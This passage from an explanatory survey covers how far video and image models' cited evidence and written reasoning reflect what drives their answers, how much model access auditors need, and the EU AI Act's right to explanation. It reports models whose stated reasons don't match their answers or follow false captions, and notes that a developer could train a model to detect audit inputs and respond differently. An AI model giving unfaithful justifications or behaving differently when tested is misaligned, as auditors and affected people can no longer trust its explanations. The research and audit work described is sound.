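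SCCM rewards crops from which another model can answer the question, and favours small ones. On V* Bench, GPT-4o could answer 75.9% of the questions from SCCM's crops alone, compared with 41.0% from those of Pixel-Reasoner, the main baseline. SCCM's crops are clearly more informative, but its answers depend on them only a little more than Pixel-Reasoner's do. The test set is small, so the last column of the table amounts to a net loss of about seven correct answers with SCCM and three with Pixel-Reasoner. On a second image benchmark, HR-Bench 4K, wrong crops lowered the SCCM model's accuracy by only 0.63 points.

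### Blacking out the evidence a model cites

In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) ran a related test on video. They trained small models to support every reasoning step with a time span and a box around the relevant object. They then blacked out the cited boxes, ran the model again, and counted how many correct answers became wrong. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size at random places in the same frames.

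The experiments used CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of colliding objects, and NExT-QA, a set of questions about real videos. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

| Blacked out | CLEVRER | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Cited boxes | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| Same-sized boxes elsewhere | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Named objects in every frame | – | 10.2 |
| Same-sized boxes elsewhere in every frame | – | 5.5 |

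On CLEVRER, the cited boxes mattered about twice as much as random ones. On NExT-QA, they mattered barely more than random ones, even though an object detector confirmed that the cited boxes tended to be on the objects named in the text. A viewer checking the boxes would have found them convincing on both datasets.

The last two rows help explain the difference. A typical citation covered two of the 16 frames, but the named object was visible in 14, so the model could find the same evidence in other frames. Removing the object from every frame changed more answers. When the question is what a baby does as a dog walks away, the answer may depend heavily on the dog without depending on any single box around it.

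When the researchers blacked out unrelated regions of the NExT-QA videos, the model's answer stayed the same in 96% to 98% of cases, but it cited the same box again in only about half of its steps. A particular box is therefore a poor guide to what the answer required. One reason is that the model was trained on example reasoning for NExT-QA that another model had written after being shown the correct answer. In 92 of 100 examples that the researchers checked, the steps only located and described things and did not address causes.

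Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy caution that a large effect in this test doesn't prove that the answer came from the written steps, because models that gave no reasoning depended on the same regions in CLEVRER. It shows only that the steps point to evidence the answer needs. The test requires only the answer, the citations and the ability to edit the clip, so a customer could run it on a closed service that provides such citations.

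### Tests on commercial models

*VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial and seven open video-language models in October 2026. It used 5,063 questions about videos and showed the models each clip without a caption, with a true caption and with a caption that got one visible fact wrong. Average accuracy was 90.1% without a caption, 98.5% with a true one and 51.9% with a false one. Of the answers that were correct without a caption, 42.8% changed to the false caption's claim and only 0.6% to another wrong answer. Among the commercial models, accuracy with false captions fell from 90.9% to 70.9% for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview and from 93.4% to 49.7% for Seed 2.1 Pro.

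Zhu and colleagues found that, in their written reasoning, models sometimes gave the caption as the grounds for their answer and explained away what the video showed. The clips differed only in the caption, so the experiment independently confirms that captions changed the answers, in agreement with these stated reasons. Such agreement can't be assumed in other cases, and the researchers treat the text as a stated justification rather than a record of the internal process.

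DEAR, a remedy for false captions, also works without access to the model's weights. One model checks for conflicts between the caption and the scene, a second step selects which evidence to hide, and a fresh run answers from the edited video without access to the earlier discussion. On 500 videos with false captions, DEAR raised the accuracy of three commercial models from 47.2–64.0% to 81.8–85.2%. But it doesn't reveal how the final run reaches its answers.

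Another way to test a model's written reasons is to ask for its rule and then check whether it follows it. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models and people how much of an object has to be coloured before it counts as that colour, then showed them drawings of partly coloured objects. In one example, GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50% and noted that an apple was mostly white, but still called it red. For objects with a strongly expected colour, it broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases. People stayed close to their rules once the researchers allowed for their tendency to overestimate the coloured area. The models estimated the area accurately, so poor perception doesn't explain their contradictions.

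*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models for contradictions by showing them two nearly identical pictures and asking both whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. When two answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But consistent answers don't show that the accompanying reasons are faithful, because a model that relied on the wrong evidence every time would also be consistent.

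Both studies used only images. In a video version of the rule test, researchers could ask a model what distinguishes pouring from pretending to pour, then show it clips that meet the stated condition to different degrees.

### What each level of access allows

Researchers with less access to a model can use fewer of the methods described in earlier sections. The table lists what each kind of access adds.

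| Access | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Label only | Reversing, shuffling or freezing a clip, or replacing its background, and seeing whether the label changes |
| Class scores | Detailed maps from occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP; deletion and insertion curves |
| Gradients for the input | Integrated gradients and other maps over pixels |
| Activations, to read | Linear probes, grouping activations into candidate concepts, training sparse autoencoders |
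| Activations and gradients together | Grad-CAM, Layer-CAM and TCAV |
| Weights, with the ability to run and change the model | All of the above, and ablation, activation patching, circuit searches, READ, relevance propagation and weight-randomisation tests |
| Training data and records | Checking which cues occurred together in training and whether test clips were included |

The boundaries between levels of access aren't strict. Masking methods can work with labels alone, for example by counting how often the model still predicts "bowling" when a region is hidden, but they then need more runs and miss changes too small to alter the label. A service could also let researchers replace activations without releasing the weights. Read-only access to activations would be enough to train a probe for leftward motion, but not to test whether the classifier uses that information.

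Training data provides information that even the complete weights don't. For instance, a model's unexpected link between a jersey and "baseball swing" is easier to understand if we know that every baseball player in the training set wore a jersey.

### The case against outside-only audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs, will miss important problems. White-box access means full access to the model, and outside-the-box access covers training data, documentation and other records. The paper is about AI systems in general, but most of its argument applies directly to video.

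Auditors can't test every possible input, so the results depend on which ones they think of, as with the tests on altered clips. Developers who know the tests can also adjust the model's answers on those inputs without fixing the underlying problem. If a service filters its inputs or outputs, the auditors can't tell whether an answer came from the model or the filter.

Casper and colleagues also consider explanations unreliable when they are computed from outside the model. Methods that alter the input and observe the output can misidentify causes, and a dishonest developer can exploit them. For example, masked clips look unlike ordinary video, so a developer could train a model to detect them and respond differently. The researchers add that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to be faithful.

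Internal access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Finding no such case in a thousand conversations is weak evidence about the next one. A classifier's failure to recover the user's politics from the model's activations at all would be stronger evidence, although a different classifier might still succeed.

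Full access doesn't guarantee a clear answer. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich could change any activation in V-JEPA 2 but couldn't establish how its classifier used motion. The background tests on UCF-101, by contrast, needed only labels. Outside tests can show that a particular cue matters, while internal access is more useful for finding cues nobody thought to test and tracing how they affect the answer. Casper and colleagues themselves call white-box and outside-the-box access necessary but not sufficient.

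Developers have reasons to withhold this access. Anyone who obtained the weights could copy an expensive product or remove its safeguards, and documents about training may contain trade secrets. Casper and colleagues also point to less respectable motives, since a thorough audit could reveal weak performance or careless risk management and lead to bad publicity or legal liability. As far as they could tell in 2024, all outside auditors of the most advanced systems had worked only with inputs, outputs and some documentation.

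They argue that developers can reduce the risk of leaks without restricting auditors this severely. One option is an interface that lets auditors run their own analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could write their tests on a mock model, and the developer would then run them on the real one. Another option is to have auditors work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and penalties can add protection, as they do in financial auditing. The interface is technically the most difficult option, because some combinations of internal numbers would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Activation patching on video would need an especially flexible interface, since it has to replace chosen values at chosen layers, positions and moments.

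### The legal right to an explanation

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation, whether or not the model is open. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

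The Act's list of high-risk uses includes several that can involve video of people, such as identifying them from a distance, detecting cheating in exams, and monitoring workers' performance and behaviour. Emotion recognition is also listed, and the Act bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. A model that sorts sports clips for a broadcaster would normally fall outside these rules. Article 13 also requires developers of high-risk systems to provide instructions and to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Where applicable, the instructions must describe any features that help explain the output.

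The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of certain regulated products.

Suppose a warehouse monitors its staff with a closed video service. The service labels a clip of one worker "resting", and a manager cuts her bonus. When she asks why, the company can explain that the system flagged twelve minutes of inactivity and that the manager relied on the flag. That describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not what in the video led to the label. She may have been bending down to repair a strap, and the label may have depended on her posture or on the break-room door behind her. The company could ask the service for written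 reasons and pass them on, but it would have no assurance that they reflected how the model produced the label.

Article 86 doesn't include a test of whether an explanation matches the model's computation. Casper and colleagues quote a stricter standard from a report by NIST, the US standards agency, under which an explanation should correctly reflect "the reason for generating the output". Neither Article 86 nor the NIST standard provides a method for finding that reason in a video model.
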